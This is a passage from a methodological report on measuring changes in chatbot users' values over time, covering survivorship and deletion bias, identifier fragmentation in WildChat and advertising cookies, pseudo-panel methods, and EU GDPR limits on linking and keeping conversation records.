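Barbosa and colleagues found this effect in Reddit users' activity. The average number of monthly posts per user rose with time on the site because less active people left. When the researchers split each cohort by how long its members stayed, they saw that people who stayed for years had posted more from the start.

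Chatterji and colleagues report that daily messages per weekly active user grew in every sign-up cohort, which they attribute to better models and to people discovering new uses. The average would also rise if light users left, and the published charts do not split cohorts by length of stay, so they do not show how much of the growth came from such departures.

Making that split is the best available way to handle the problem. In the example, the 800 people who stayed would have had a dutiful share of 37.5 percent from the start, so the apparent decline would vanish. The analyst needs an account identifier that lasts until the person leaves, but does not have to track that person's values. The method works poorly for people who take long breaks and for recent cohorts whose members have not had time to leave. It also can't show what happens to people's values after they quit.

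### Movers who cancel out

A cohort average shows only net change. Dividing the cohort further, for example by age and country, would reveal some opposing changes, but others could still cancel out within the smaller groups.

Economists face the same gap when they want to know how many families moved into or out of poverty but have only separate surveys of household income. *Measuring poverty dynamics with synthetic panels based on cross-sections* addresses it with synthetic panels, which use different households at each date to estimate how the same households would have moved. Two separate surveys contain no direct evidence of how closely a household's later income is related to its earlier income, so the analyst has to make an assumption about it.

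For values, that assumption can determine the answer. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve at both dates and that half of users fall on each side of a dividing line. If *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores, the share of people who cross the line is:

share who cross = arccos(*r*) / π

About 14 percent cross if the correlation is 0.9, and about 30 percent if it is 0.59. The averages are identical in both cases, so the analyst would have to take the correlation from a study that measured the same people twice.

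A company that holds account identifiers could do better by linking each user's messages internally and publishing only totals. It could count how many users moved in each direction and suppress any group of fewer than 100, as the data clean room did. Because scoring errors would inflate that count, the company could instead estimate how much true drift varies between people. With six usable messages per person over 14 and a half months, it would need at least 1.5 million users to distinguish that variation from independent noise.

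### Sign-up date, time since sign-up and calendar date

Even if nobody quit, an analyst could not fully explain a trend in a cohort's average. Using ChatGPT for longer might change people, society might be changing, and people who signed up later might have been different to begin with. With straight-line effects, the average score is:

score = *a* × years since sign-up + *p* × calendar year + *c* × sign-up year

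The calendar year equals the sign-up year plus the years since sign-up, so adding any number to *a* and *c* and subtracting the same number from *p* gives the same scores. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2020) makes the equivalent point about age, date of birth and date of observation, which contain only two pieces of information because any two determine the third.

Suppose every cohort's family duty score falls by 0.04 a year and all cohorts have the same score on any given date. Perhaps society is becoming less dutiful by 0.04 a year and ChatGPT has no effect. Or perhaps society is stable, each year of using ChatGPT lowers people's scores by 0.04, and each year's new users start 0.04 lower than the previous year's did. Both explanations fit the logs exactly, and adding more users wouldn't help the analyst choose between them. Users also age by a year for each year of experience they gain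 with ChatGPT, so aging could explain the decline too.

The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends, not sudden jumps such as those after a model release. Assumptions from outside the logs can also narrow the range of possible trends, an approach that Fosse and Winship (2019) developed for age, period and cohort effects. In the example, the data show that *a* + *p* = −0.04. If the analyst assumes that neither effect is positive, each must lie between −0.04 and 0. If surveys of the general public showed that the calendar trend was no steeper than −0.01, the effect of time since sign-up would lie between −0.04 and −0.03. This conclusion would depend on whether the public trend applied to ChatGPT's users and whether successive models had gradually changed how people wrote.

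### Deaton's pseudo-panel

In 1985, the economist Angus Deaton proposed a way to treat cohort averages almost as if each cohort were a person whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly. Verbeek (2007), in *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections*, explains the method and later work on it. It is useful for studying how two things change together, such as whether people who turn to ChatGPT for more personal advice become less dutiful. For person *i* at time *t*:

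duty(*i*, *t*) = *β* × advice(*i*, *t*) + *u*(*i*) + noise

The aim is to estimate *β*, the change in duty that goes with one more unit of advice-seeking. A simple comparison between people would be misleading if those who sought more advice had been less dutiful all along, because their usual level, *u*, would differ. An analyst who had followed the same people could remove *u* by subtracting each person's average. Deaton's method has three steps that achieve something similar with different people at each date:

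1. Group people by a trait that does not change, such as year of birth.
2. Calculate each group's average duty and advice-seeking at each date.
3. Subtract each group's own average over time, and see whether duty moves with advice-seeking in what remains.

The third step works because a complete cohort contains the same people at every date, so its average usual level stays constant. A sample from the cohort contains different people each time, so its average usual level varies by chance. This sampling error also affects the averages for advice-seeking and tends to distort the estimate of *β*.

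Suppose the true cohort averages for advice-seeking have a variance of 0.01 over time, and individuals within a cohort have a variance of 1. An average over 200 people has a sampling variance of 1/200, or 0.005, so the observed averages have a variance of 0.015. If the sampling errors in duty and advice-seeking are unrelated, the analyst will recover only 0.01/0.015, or two-thirds, of the true *β*. With 2,000 people, the analyst will recover about 95 percent.

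Deaton's solution was to estimate the sampling error from the differences between individuals within each cohort, and then subtract it:

*β* = (observed covariance − sampling covariance) / (observed variance − sampling variance)

The covariances measure how duty and advice-seeking move together. Verbeek notes that most applied studies skip the correction and rely on large cohorts instead. Several well-known studies averaged between 80 and 520 people per cohort at each date, but Paul Devereux later argued that 2,000 or more might be necessary. OpenAI could easily exceed that number. It would also need cohorts whose advice-seeking had changed by different amounts, because if all had changed equally, the analyst could not separate the effect of advice from other changes over the same period.

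The larger difficulty is that Deaton's method assumes a stable population. A national survey can draw a new sample of people born in 1960 whether or not they took part last time, which is why repeated surveys suffer less from attrition, the loss of participants, than panels do. OpenAI can't sample current messages from people who signed up in 2024 and have since stopped using ChatGPT. The membership of its active-user cohorts therefore changes over time, and larger samples don't fix this. Splitting cohorts by length of stay would make their membership more stable, but the result would apply only to people who stayed. Verbeek also warns that recovering individual dynamics from this kind of data, such as how far a person's past values predict their present ones, requires strong assumptions that are often hard to test.

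### Deleted chats and refusals

Deletion causes bias when people who have changed are more or less likely to delete their chats than people who have not. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 users shift away from family duty. Of these, 40 percent delete their chats, perhaps because the chats followed a painful quarrel, while 10 percent of the other 900 do. The surviving chats come from 60 people who shifted and 810 who did not, so the shift appears in 6.9 percent of the remaining users instead of 10 percent.

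A cohort average would be wrong by the same amount. If all 1,000 users had begun with a strong sense of duty, the true share still expressing it would be 90 percent, but the share in the surviving chats would be 93.1 percent. Adding more users with the same deletion habits would not reduce the error. If both groups had deleted chats at the same rate, the sample would have been smaller but the percentage would have been correct.

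An analyst who sees only the 6.9 percent can test how much deletion might have skewed it. If people who shifted were half as likely as others to keep their chats, the true figure would be 12.9 percent. If they were twice as likely, it would be 3.6 percent. OpenAI could measure the overall deletion rate but couldn't tell from it which of these figures is closer to the truth.

Research on Twitter shows that missing posts can distort a sample's politics. For *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023), Elmas tried in October 2021 to retrieve 3.48 million randomly chosen tweets from 2020 and found only 61 percent. Just 15 percent of tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory remained, compared with 70 percent of those about the iPhone. On controversial topics, the users whose tweets survived leaned further left than the original set of users. Elmas also cites an earlier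 study of 30 events in which an average of 80 percent of tweets survived and the remaining text was largely representative. A sample's text can evidently stay much the same even when more tweets are lost from one political side than the other.

The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect. The losses on Twitter came mainly from account suspensions, which are more like OpenAI's exclusion of banned accounts than a user's deletion of a private chat. People may also have different reasons for deleting private conversations than for deleting public posts.

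Deletion could create a false trend as well as distort the overall level. If OpenAI removed deleted chats when it ran the analysis, users had a year longer to delete conversations from June 2024 than those from June 2025. If they were more likely to delete emotional messages than others, such messages would make up a smaller share of the older data, and users would seem to have become more emotional over time.

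Elmas recommends collecting posts as they appear. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by scoring each message soon after the user sends it and adding the score to a running total for the cohort. The company could keep the total after the text is deleted.

Following sign-up cohorts would not help with people who refuse to let the company use their messages. Leaving them out does not bias the measured trend if the proportion who refuse is stable and their values change at the same rate as other users', even if the values themselves differ. But people who care about privacy may also respond differently to a chatbot's advice. If 20 percent of users refuse and 10 percent of the rest change their values, the share of all users who change could be from 8 percent, if nobody who refuses changes, to 28 percent, if everyone who refuses does.

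## WildChat and web cookies: one person under many identifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI can tell which account wrote a message, but outside researchers often rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that has no accounts. To follow one person through it, they have to guess from IP addresses and browser details which conversations belong together. Online advertisers had the same problem with cookies, and people who studied their experiments have worked out how badly results can be distorted when one person's records are split across several identifiers.

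### A public dataset without accounts

Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected the conversations in *WildChat* (2024) from two free chatbots they ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors had to agree twice to the collection and sharing of their data before they could chat. The researchers recorded the messages, the visitor's IP address and the request headers, which are details a browser sends to a website, such as its version and preferred languages.

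This version of the dataset runs from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 addresses. Before publishing it, the researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same each time the address appears. They point out that others could use the hashes and headers to link one user's conversations, but they don't provide those links themselves.

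Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) object in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that people may hold back when they know strangers will read their conversations. Many WildChat users did not hold back much, however. Automatic filters flagged about 10 percent of their messages as toxic, and most of the flagged messages were sexual. Fiction may be a bigger obstacle to studying values, because a character's choices, such as abandoning her parents, are poor evidence of the user's own values. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62 percent of English opening prompts asked for creative writing or other help with writing.

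### One person as several users, several people as one

Suppose Teresa uses WildChat on her home broadband, on her phone's mobile network and at the office. She has three IP addresses, so she appears as three users. Her broadband provider may also give her a new IP address from time to time, and each one makes her appear as another user. Everyone in her office may share one IP address, so that all their conversations appear to come from a single user.

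Zhao and colleagues saw users' IP addresses change even within conversations. Their server stored each exchange separately, so they reassembled 2.7 million exchanges into conversations by matching the earlier text, the address and the headers. Sometimes they had to relax the address match because a user's connection had changed partway through. They could still link those exchanges because each new request repeated the conversation so far. Separate conversations have no such repeated text, so if Teresa's address changes between two of them, the link is lost.

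Headers can help separate people who share an address. They usually depend on the device and rarely change in the short run, but they can change when the browser updates, which will happen many times over two years. Requiring both the hash and the headers to match will therefore split more individuals into several apparent users, while ignoring the headers will merge more people into one.

Hicke and Tomlinson, who compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, tried to screen out shared networks by dropping any hash that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 hashes but about 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of their original data. The rule would miss two flatmates who write in the same language, and it would discard one person who used the chatbot every day for a year. *PromptPrint* (2026) tests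 whether software can recognise people by the way they write prompts, but shared and changing addresses unavoidably introduce errors into the labels used to check the software's guesses.

### Few long records

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, contains 4,743,336 conversations under 2,641,054 identifiers. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95 percent of these identifiers had a single conversation and about 99 percent had fewer than ten. Only 837, or about one in 3,200, had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum the researchers set for people who donated their ChatGPT histories.

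An identifier with only one conversation can't show change, so at most about one in twenty identifiers can be used to track it. The single conversations are also ambiguous, because ten people who each tried the chatbot once would leave the same trace as one person who used it ten times, each time from a new address.

The 837 long records do not necessarily represent 837 people. A random 300 of them averaged 418 conversations, well above the limit of 161 that Hicke and Tomlinson used to exclude shared networks. They would discard a record of that average length as a probable office, while the other team would count it as one devoted user. Some of the records probably come from programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found large bursts of identically worded requests in the later months, for tasks such as translation, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

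Unreliable identifiers may explain some differences between the Copilot and WildChat datasets. Over time, Copilot users narrowed the range of things they used the chatbot for by 10 to 30 percent, while all but the most active WildChat users widened theirs. If more people came to share an address, the range of uses recorded for it would widen even if each person did the same thing every day. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that unreliable identifiers also help to explain why light and heavy users looked so alike in WildChat. Zhu and colleagues used the same hashes to find that users settle early into habitual wording, though mixing people together should make such habits harder to detect.

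### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses WildChat to study changes in values directly. It proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs from training data, repeat them to users, and then learn from users whose beliefs they have reinforced. If this loop is strong enough, a population's ideas should become less varied. The researchers looked for this loss of variety in about 838,000 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users.

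They first had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "government". Clustering software arranged the resulting 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad families nearer the root. Another model picked out the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure the diversity of a set of messages, the researchers drew pairs of concepts from it and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the whole tree has *N* concepts and that branch has *n*, then:

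diversity = 1 − log(average of *N*/*n*) / log(*N*)

Diversity is 1 when every pair of concepts meets only at the root, so that *n* equals *N*, and 0 when all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a set whose pairs all meet in a branch of 1,000 would score 0.5.

Repetition strongly affects this formula because an identical pair contributes a ratio of a million to the average, while an unrelated pair contributes 1. If 1 percent of pairs were identical and the rest were unrelated, diversity would fall to 0.33. A few prolific users who kept returning to one subject could therefore lower the overall diversity figure. The researchers reduced this risk by removing conversations whose first 75 characters also appeared in more than 75 others.

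The measure also records the topics people write about, not the positions they take. Both of Teresa's messages might yield the concept "duty to parents", although her view of that duty had changed. A population that became bitterly divided over a single issue could score as less diverse.

Qiu and colleagues tested two predictions. The first was that diversity would decline over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The second was that the trend would turn downwards when WildChat switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human data. To test this, they fitted separate curves before and after each switch and compared their slopes, a method called a regression kink design. This works only if other influences, such as the seasons or the growth of the user base, change smoothly around the date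 of the switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, but other measures gave inconsistent results for one of them, a GPT-3.5 update in early 2024.

All of these tests pooled everyone's messages by time period, so the results could arise without any individual changing, for instance if people with wide interests left after an update. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis on the most active 1 percent of users, allowing each a different usual level of diversity. They estimated how diversity changed with each additional update, adjusting for time, language and several other factors. The estimated effect was negative for all six measures but statistically significant for only two. For the main measure, which drew on 181 users, the effect was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

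Those 181 "users" are still identifiers, and the most active identifiers are the most likely to be shared. The result is also an average, so opposite changes could have cancelled out. Even if the drop is real, its timing is not enough to show that a feedback loop caused it, because a new version may give different answers that lead to different follow-up questions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, say they are unsure why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments with longer records.

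### How split records distort an effect

Split records also cause problems in randomised experiments. In *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, Lin and Misra (2021) analysed what happens when a researcher mistakes one person's devices for different people. They begin with two shoppers who each buy one item, although one sees two advertisements and the other sees four, so the number of advertisements has no effect on purchases. The table lists each shopper's computer and phone separately, with the advertisements divided between them in two possible ways.

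| | Purchases | Ads, first case | Ads, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First shopper's computer** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **First shopper's phone** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Second shopper's computer** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Second shopper's phone** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Estimated effect of one ad** | | +0.4 | −0.4 |

In the first case, the advertisements mostly appear on the device that the shopper buys from, so they seem to work. In the second, they mostly appear on the other device and seem to discourage people from buying. A chatbot company could make the same mistake with Teresa. If she uses her phone for family matters and her laptop for spreadsheets, her phone record will contain a lot of personal advice and a lot of talk about duty. An analyst who thought the two records belonged to two women might conclude that advice makes people talk more about duty.

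Lin and Misra divide the bias into three parts. Splitting purchases across records makes each record's response look too small. Splitting advertisements means a purchase on one device is never credited to an advertisement on another. The third part is the false association in the table, which arises when people see advertisements and buy on the same favourite device, or when an advertisement moves a purchase from one device to another. The first part always shrinks the estimate, but the other two can raise or lower it.

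In one special case, the total bias is simple. Suppose each person has *J* records, and the experimenter assigns advertisements to each record independently and at the same average rate. Each extra advertisement raises the person's total purchases by *β*. Let *λ*(*j*) be the share of purchases that the person makes on record *j*, and suppose that advertising does not alter these shares. One more advertisement on record *j* then raises the purchases on that same record by:

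*λ*(*j*) × *β*

The experimenter's estimate is the average of this quantity over the *J* records. Since the shares add up to 1, their average is 1/*J*, so:

estimated effect = *β* / *J*

With three records per person, the experimenter finds a third of the true effect and can correct it by multiplying by three. But the corrected estimate's margin of error is at least √*J* times what it would have been with complete records, where *J* is the number of records per person.

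If one person's records receive different amounts of advertising, even a randomised experiment can get the sign of the effect wrong. In one of Lin and Misra's examples, one device gets three advertisements on average and the other gets one. The true effect is positive, but the estimate is too high if people make more than seven-eighths of their purchases on the first device, too low if they make between three-eighths and seven-eighths, and negative if they make less than three-eighths. This error does not shrink as the sample grows. An analyst therefore cannot tell the direction of the bias without knowing how both exposure and behaviour are spread across a person's records, and nobody knows this for WildChat.

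In real data, splitting people across identifiers can bias estimates upwards. Lin and Misra took 391,195 customer records from an online retailer, in which a vendor had already matched each person's devices, and split them by computer, phone and tablet. This raised the apparent effect of search advertisements on visits to the retailer's site by 40 percent, and that of display advertisements by 88 percent. The split also tripled the number of apparent customers, which narrowed the margins of error, and these no longer included the estimates from the complete records. The retailer had not assigned the advertisements at random, so even the complete records do not show their true effect, but the gap between the two sets of estimates comes entirely from the splitting.

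Linking some of the records does not reliably reduce the bias. In Lin and Misra's simulations, partly linked data often gave estimates further from the truth than unlinked data did, and sometimes erred in the opposite direction. They prefer to group records by traits that all of a person's devices share, such as postcode, age, gender and education, and analyse each group's totals. Teresa's phone and laptop would then fall into the same group without anyone matching them. The estimates are less precise, and because they describe groups, the method could help measure an average change in values but not identify who had changed.

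### Cookies per person

Few organisations can measure how many records a person typically has, because that requires matching people to their cookies, and a researcher who could do that would not need to rely on cookies. Facebook could do it for people who logged in. *People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) used data from Atlas, Facebook's service for placing advertisements on other websites. Atlas's cookies contained a scrambled version of the user's Facebook identifier.

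In July 2015 alone, 51 percent of people had more than one cookie and over 10 percent had more than ten. About half of all cookies came from people with at least eight. These counts are probably too low, because some people never logged in to Facebook on some of their devices.

Coey and Bailey combined these counts with the results of two real advertising experiments that had assigned people to see a campaign or not. They then simulated assigning individual cookies instead. The simulated experiments measured only 30.4 percent of the true effect and needed two to three times as many people to detect an effect equally reliably. With 2.5 million people, an experiment on spending would have detected the effect 65 percent of the time by assigning people, but only 36 percent of the time by assigning cookies. People with several cookies added so much noise that the advertiser would have done better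 without their data.

The same dilution would affect an experiment on values. Suppose each person has three cookies, and a blunter chatbot lowers a person's family duty score by 0.1 for each cookie that gets it, or by 0.3 if all three do. The company tosses a coin for each cookie to decide whether it gets the blunt version or the usual one. Whichever version a cookie gets, one of the person's other two cookies gets the blunt version on average. Cookies with the blunt version therefore belong to people with an average of two blunt cookies, whose scores fall by 0.2, and the rest belong to people with an average of one, whose scores fall by 0.1. The measured difference is 0.1, a third of the true effect.

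Multiplying by three gives the right answer here because each extra cookie has the same effect. If the first blunt cookie mattered more than the second and third, the result would also depend on how many cookies the company had assigned to the blunt version. Coey and Bailey show that with a fair coin, the correction still works if each extra cookie's effect is larger or smaller than the previous one's by a constant amount.

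### Google's experiments on learning

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used cookies at Google to study whether people who see poor ads learn, over months, to ignore ads in general. They could not measure this by showing one group more ads and watching its clicks, because the extra ads also change the number of clicks immediately. That immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and it was often much larger than the gradual change in people.

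Their first solution was to add a "post-period". After months of different treatment, both groups see the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in their behaviour comes from what they experienced before. This gives a result only at the end. Their second solution adds another group that gets the new treatment, with its cookies drawn afresh each day from a large pool that normally gets the old one. Both this group and the long-term group see the same thing on a given day, but only the long-term group has had time to learn from it. Comparing them day by day shows the learning as it happens.

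Both designs would suit a study of chatbots and values, because a new model can also immediately affect how people write. If the company gave half its users a new model for three months and then gave everyone the same model, any difference in family duty scores that remained between the two groups could not be an immediate response to the model.

Across ten changes to the advertising system, Google users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell with the quality of the advertisements they had seen, then levelled off. As a result, the company cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. But Hohnhold and colleagues measured changes in willingness to click only for whole groups, not for single users, and most of their studies lasted about three months.

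They also considered whether the results merely reflected peculiarities of long-lasting cookies. They thought this unlikely because the quality of the advertisements predicted the size of the effect, larger changes had larger effects, and comparisons that should have shown no effect showed none. These are good reasons to believe that the people behind the surviving cookies learned, but weaker reasons to believe that people whose cookies had disappeared learned as much. A person who cleared her cookies or switched devices could also have received a mixture of treatments, which would make the measured learning too small.

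### How many identifiers survive

Three months is a short time compared with the 27 months between Teresa's messages. If a service loses 10 percent of its identifiers each month, the share that remains after *m* months is 0.9 to the power of *m*:

| Time | Identifiers remaining |
|---|---|
| **3 months** | 73% |
| **1 year** | 28% |
| **2 years** | 8% |
| **27 months** | 6% |

For a large company, 8 percent may be enough, since a million identifiers would leave 80,000 after two years, and an average can be estimated quite precisely from that many. Which users remain matters more than how many, and *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses survivorship and selection bias as well as the instability of cookies.

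Suppose that 1,000 people are split into two equal groups. The settled group use one device and rarely clear their cookies, so they lose 2 percent of their identifiers a month. The restless group lose 18 percent. The overall loss in the first month is still 10 percent, but after two years 308 identifiers remain from the settled group and only 4 from the restless group. If 60 percent of settled people and 40 percent of restless people have a strong sense of family duty, the share with that value rises from 50 percent of all identifiers at the start to 60 percent of the remaining identifiers, even though nobody's values have changed.

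As with people who quit ChatGPT, the analyst can remove this false trend by comparing the survivors only with their own earlier scores. But this comparison includes almost none of the restless half, so it would hardly show a collapse in their sense of duty. A loss rate that slows as identifiers age is one warning sign. In this example, 312 identifiers survive for two years, instead of the 80 that a constant 10 percent loss would leave, because the people who lose identifiers quickly drop out of the sample early.

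Unlike people who quit, people who lose an identifier usually return and are counted as new users. Suppose the same 1,000 people use a service for two years, losing identifiers at a constant rate of 10 percent a month and getting new ones immediately. The service will record 3,400 users. At the end, 72 percent of the current identifiers will be less than a year old, although everyone has used the service for two years. If these people's values had changed gradually, much of the change would appear as a difference between old and new users.

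The possibility that one person has several identifiers complicates the finding that Copilot's population changed mainly because newcomers behaved differently. Microsoft identified users by a mix of account logins and cookies, and Hicke and Tomlinson counted someone as new if the identifier had not appeared in the first three months of 2024. An experienced user who cleared her cookies in May would have counted as a newcomer with unusually advanced habits. It is unclear how many such users there were.

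### False joins

Mistakenly joining two strangers' records makes their differences look like one person's change of mind. If half of all users think grown children owe their parents care, two strangers will disagree about it half the time. In 1,000 pairs of records, 100 false joins would produce about 50 people who appear to have switched sides. The switches would run equally in both directions, so the average would stay the same while gross change, the share of people who appear to switch, rose from zero to 5 percent.

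False joins cause even larger errors in estimates of how much drift varies between people. In the Dutch panel, the figures for two years of drift (0.045) and the gap between two strangers (0.75) correspond to variances of about 0.002 and 0.56. If one pair in 280 joined two strangers, the false joins would add as much variance as everyone else's real drift.

To count the people whose values changed, an analyst should accept only links that are nearly certain, even if that means losing most of the sample. More false links are tolerable if the analyst needs only an average, provided that the people wrongly linked resemble each other on average. That condition can fail when, for example, an office replaces its older staff with younger people. Its shared IP address may then show a decline in support for family duty even though no employee's values changed.

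Researchers could compare records a few days apart, when real drift should be negligible, and treat the differences as the normal level of error. But this would miss the error that builds up as addresses pass to new people. If 1 percent of addresses passed to a new person each month, only about 1 percent of pairs would link two different people after a month, but 21 percent would after two years. By then, the typical false change across all pairs would be about 0.35, nearly eight times the real drift, and it would have grown gradually, as a real change in values would.

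## European data law: keeping, linking and deleting conversations

A company that runs its own chatbot can use Teresa's account to identify her records, but in the European Union it needs a legal ground for connecting them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, attaches conditions to each step of a long study of individuals. It does not ban such studies or set a fixed deadline for deleting conversations.

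Suppose Teresa lives in the EU, and her chatbot's provider plans to score every user's political and moral views once a month for three years. Software will read each month's conversations and rate, for example, her sense of duty to family and her position on immigration. The provider will store her 36 sets of scores under a code instead of her name.

### Pseudonymised data and *EDPS v SRB*

Under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, data are pseudonymised when nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information, and the holder keeps that information separate and secure. The provider's scores would qualify if one department held them and another held the table that matches codes to accounts. Pseudonymisation makes a leak less harmful, but the GDPR still applies to the project because the provider still has the table.

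Lawyers disagreed for years about how the law applies to outsiders who receive such data without the table. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, which arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Five people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share the comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

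The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings, and all of them bear on the provider's plan:

- A personal opinion is an expression of its author's thinking and so is necessarily linked to that person. Teresa's remark about what children owe their parents is therefore information about Teresa, whatever else it concerns.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
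- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collected them, at the time of collection. The provider would have to tell Teresa about a university partner even if the university could never work out who she was.

The SRB falls under a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the Court reads the relevant parts of the two laws the same way, as Osborne Clarke's *IT and data* explains.

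The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied the judgment in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If the university analyses the scores on the provider's instructions, the scores are personal data for both the university and the provider. If the university designs and runs its own study, the EDPB would judge from the university's position whether the scores are personal data, as it would for an independent institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital.

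The university would still have to ensure that the risk of identifying users is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. That risk includes any method of identification that the university could easily hire someone else to carry out. A contractual promise not to identify anyone is weaker than a legal prohibition, and the EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. If even a few users in the file remain identifiable, the GDPR covers the whole file.

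These guidelines are not final. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation ran until 30 October 2026. The EDPB's guidelines on pseudonymisation date from January 2025, before the judgment. Under these, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), data remain personal if someone could attribute them to an individual with additional information. It is still disputed how much of that position will survive the judgment.

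### Purpose and storage

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter, Article 5 of the GDPR bars the provider from reusing their words for an incompatible purpose or keeping them in identifiable form for longer than its purposes require. Both limits are looser for scientific research. In its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose and accepts longer storage, including for later projects that build on the first results.

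The provider still needs a legal basis for the processing. One possibility is its "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against users' interests and rights. The EDPB says that genuine research can carry significant weight in that balance, even when a company does it for profit.

Whether the three-year project is genuine research depends on how the provider runs it. The EDPB lists six signs: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge or wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that shows all six can be presumed to qualify, while one that lacks some needs a justification. In the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up qualifies when it studies bias in AI models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results, but a retailer that analyses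 its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not. If the provider used the monthly scores only to make its chatbot more persuasive or to keep subscribers, its project would look much more like the retailer's.

A research project could justify keeping the conversations as well as the scores, so that a newer model can rescore them, but it would have to show that it needs the text.

### Political and religious beliefs

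Article 9 is the hardest obstacle. It prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or certain other sensitive matters, unless a specific exception applies. Teresa's immigration score clearly falls under it. Her family duty score may too, because a moral view could count as a philosophical belief or hint at her religion.

Article 9 applies even if the provider only infers sensitive facts about users. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice extended the protection to data that reveal such facts indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. Software that misjudges people's values as often as the software in Yun and colleagues' study did would therefore still be handling sensitive data.

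The EDPB describes three exceptions that research can use: an EU or national law may authorise the work, with safeguards; the person may give explicit consent; or the person may have manifestly made the information public, for example on social media. A legitimate interest is not an exception. Teresa's chats are private, so the third exception does not cover them. National laws differ, so the provider might need consent in one country and not in another. Where it needs consent, it can ask for broad consent to an area of research, with extra safeguards because the exact purposes are not yet known, or ask again for each new project.

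Relying on users' consent loses the provider little precision. With ten scored conversations a month for three years, the error in one person's estimated yearly drift is about 0.06, compared with a typical drift of 0.04. If the errors are independent and the provider knows the size of the noise, about 300 people are enough to show that drift varies from person to person, compared with more than 20 billion people under a 30-day window.

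The drawback is that volunteers may not represent other users. In the earlier example, where a fifth of users refused, the true share whose values had changed lay between 8 and 28 percent. If only 5 percent consented, and the same proportion of them had changed, the true share could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 95.5 percent.

### Identifiers that nobody has to keep

Some companies prefer not to be able to track a user for three years. A provider might replace every user's code monthly and destroy the tables linking old codes to users, which leaves it unable to find a user's earlier records even when she asks for them. Article 11 of the GDPR allows for this, because a company whose purposes don't require it to identify people need not keep or collect identifying information merely to comply with the regulation.

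If the company can show that it cannot identify Teresa, she loses her rights to see, correct or erase those records, unless she supplies information that identifies them as hers. Where the text survives, quoting one of her messages word for word might be enough. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* (2025), the EDPB puts the burden of proof on the company. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* reports calls for the EDPB to revisit that position, made at an event with 115 participants held after *EDPS v SRB*.

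Article 11 does not help the three-year project, because the provider must match Teresa's account to her code every month. It matters for everyone else's logs. No rule obliges a company to keep a person's record intact so that she or a researcher can read it later.

### Erasure and the research exceptions

In the twentieth month, Teresa withdraws her consent and asks the provider to erase her scores. Article 17 generally entitles her to that. Article 17(3)(d) makes an exception for research only if the provider has proper safeguards and erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

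Losing one person's data would hardly impair a study of thousands. The provider's better argument is that deletions as a whole bias the remaining data if people whose values have changed delete more often than others. The provider has some basis for counting all requests together, because the exception refers to the effect of the *right* to erasure. But the exception removes only the duty to erase. If Teresa's consent was the provider's only legal ground for holding her political scores, the provider would need another ground to keep them.

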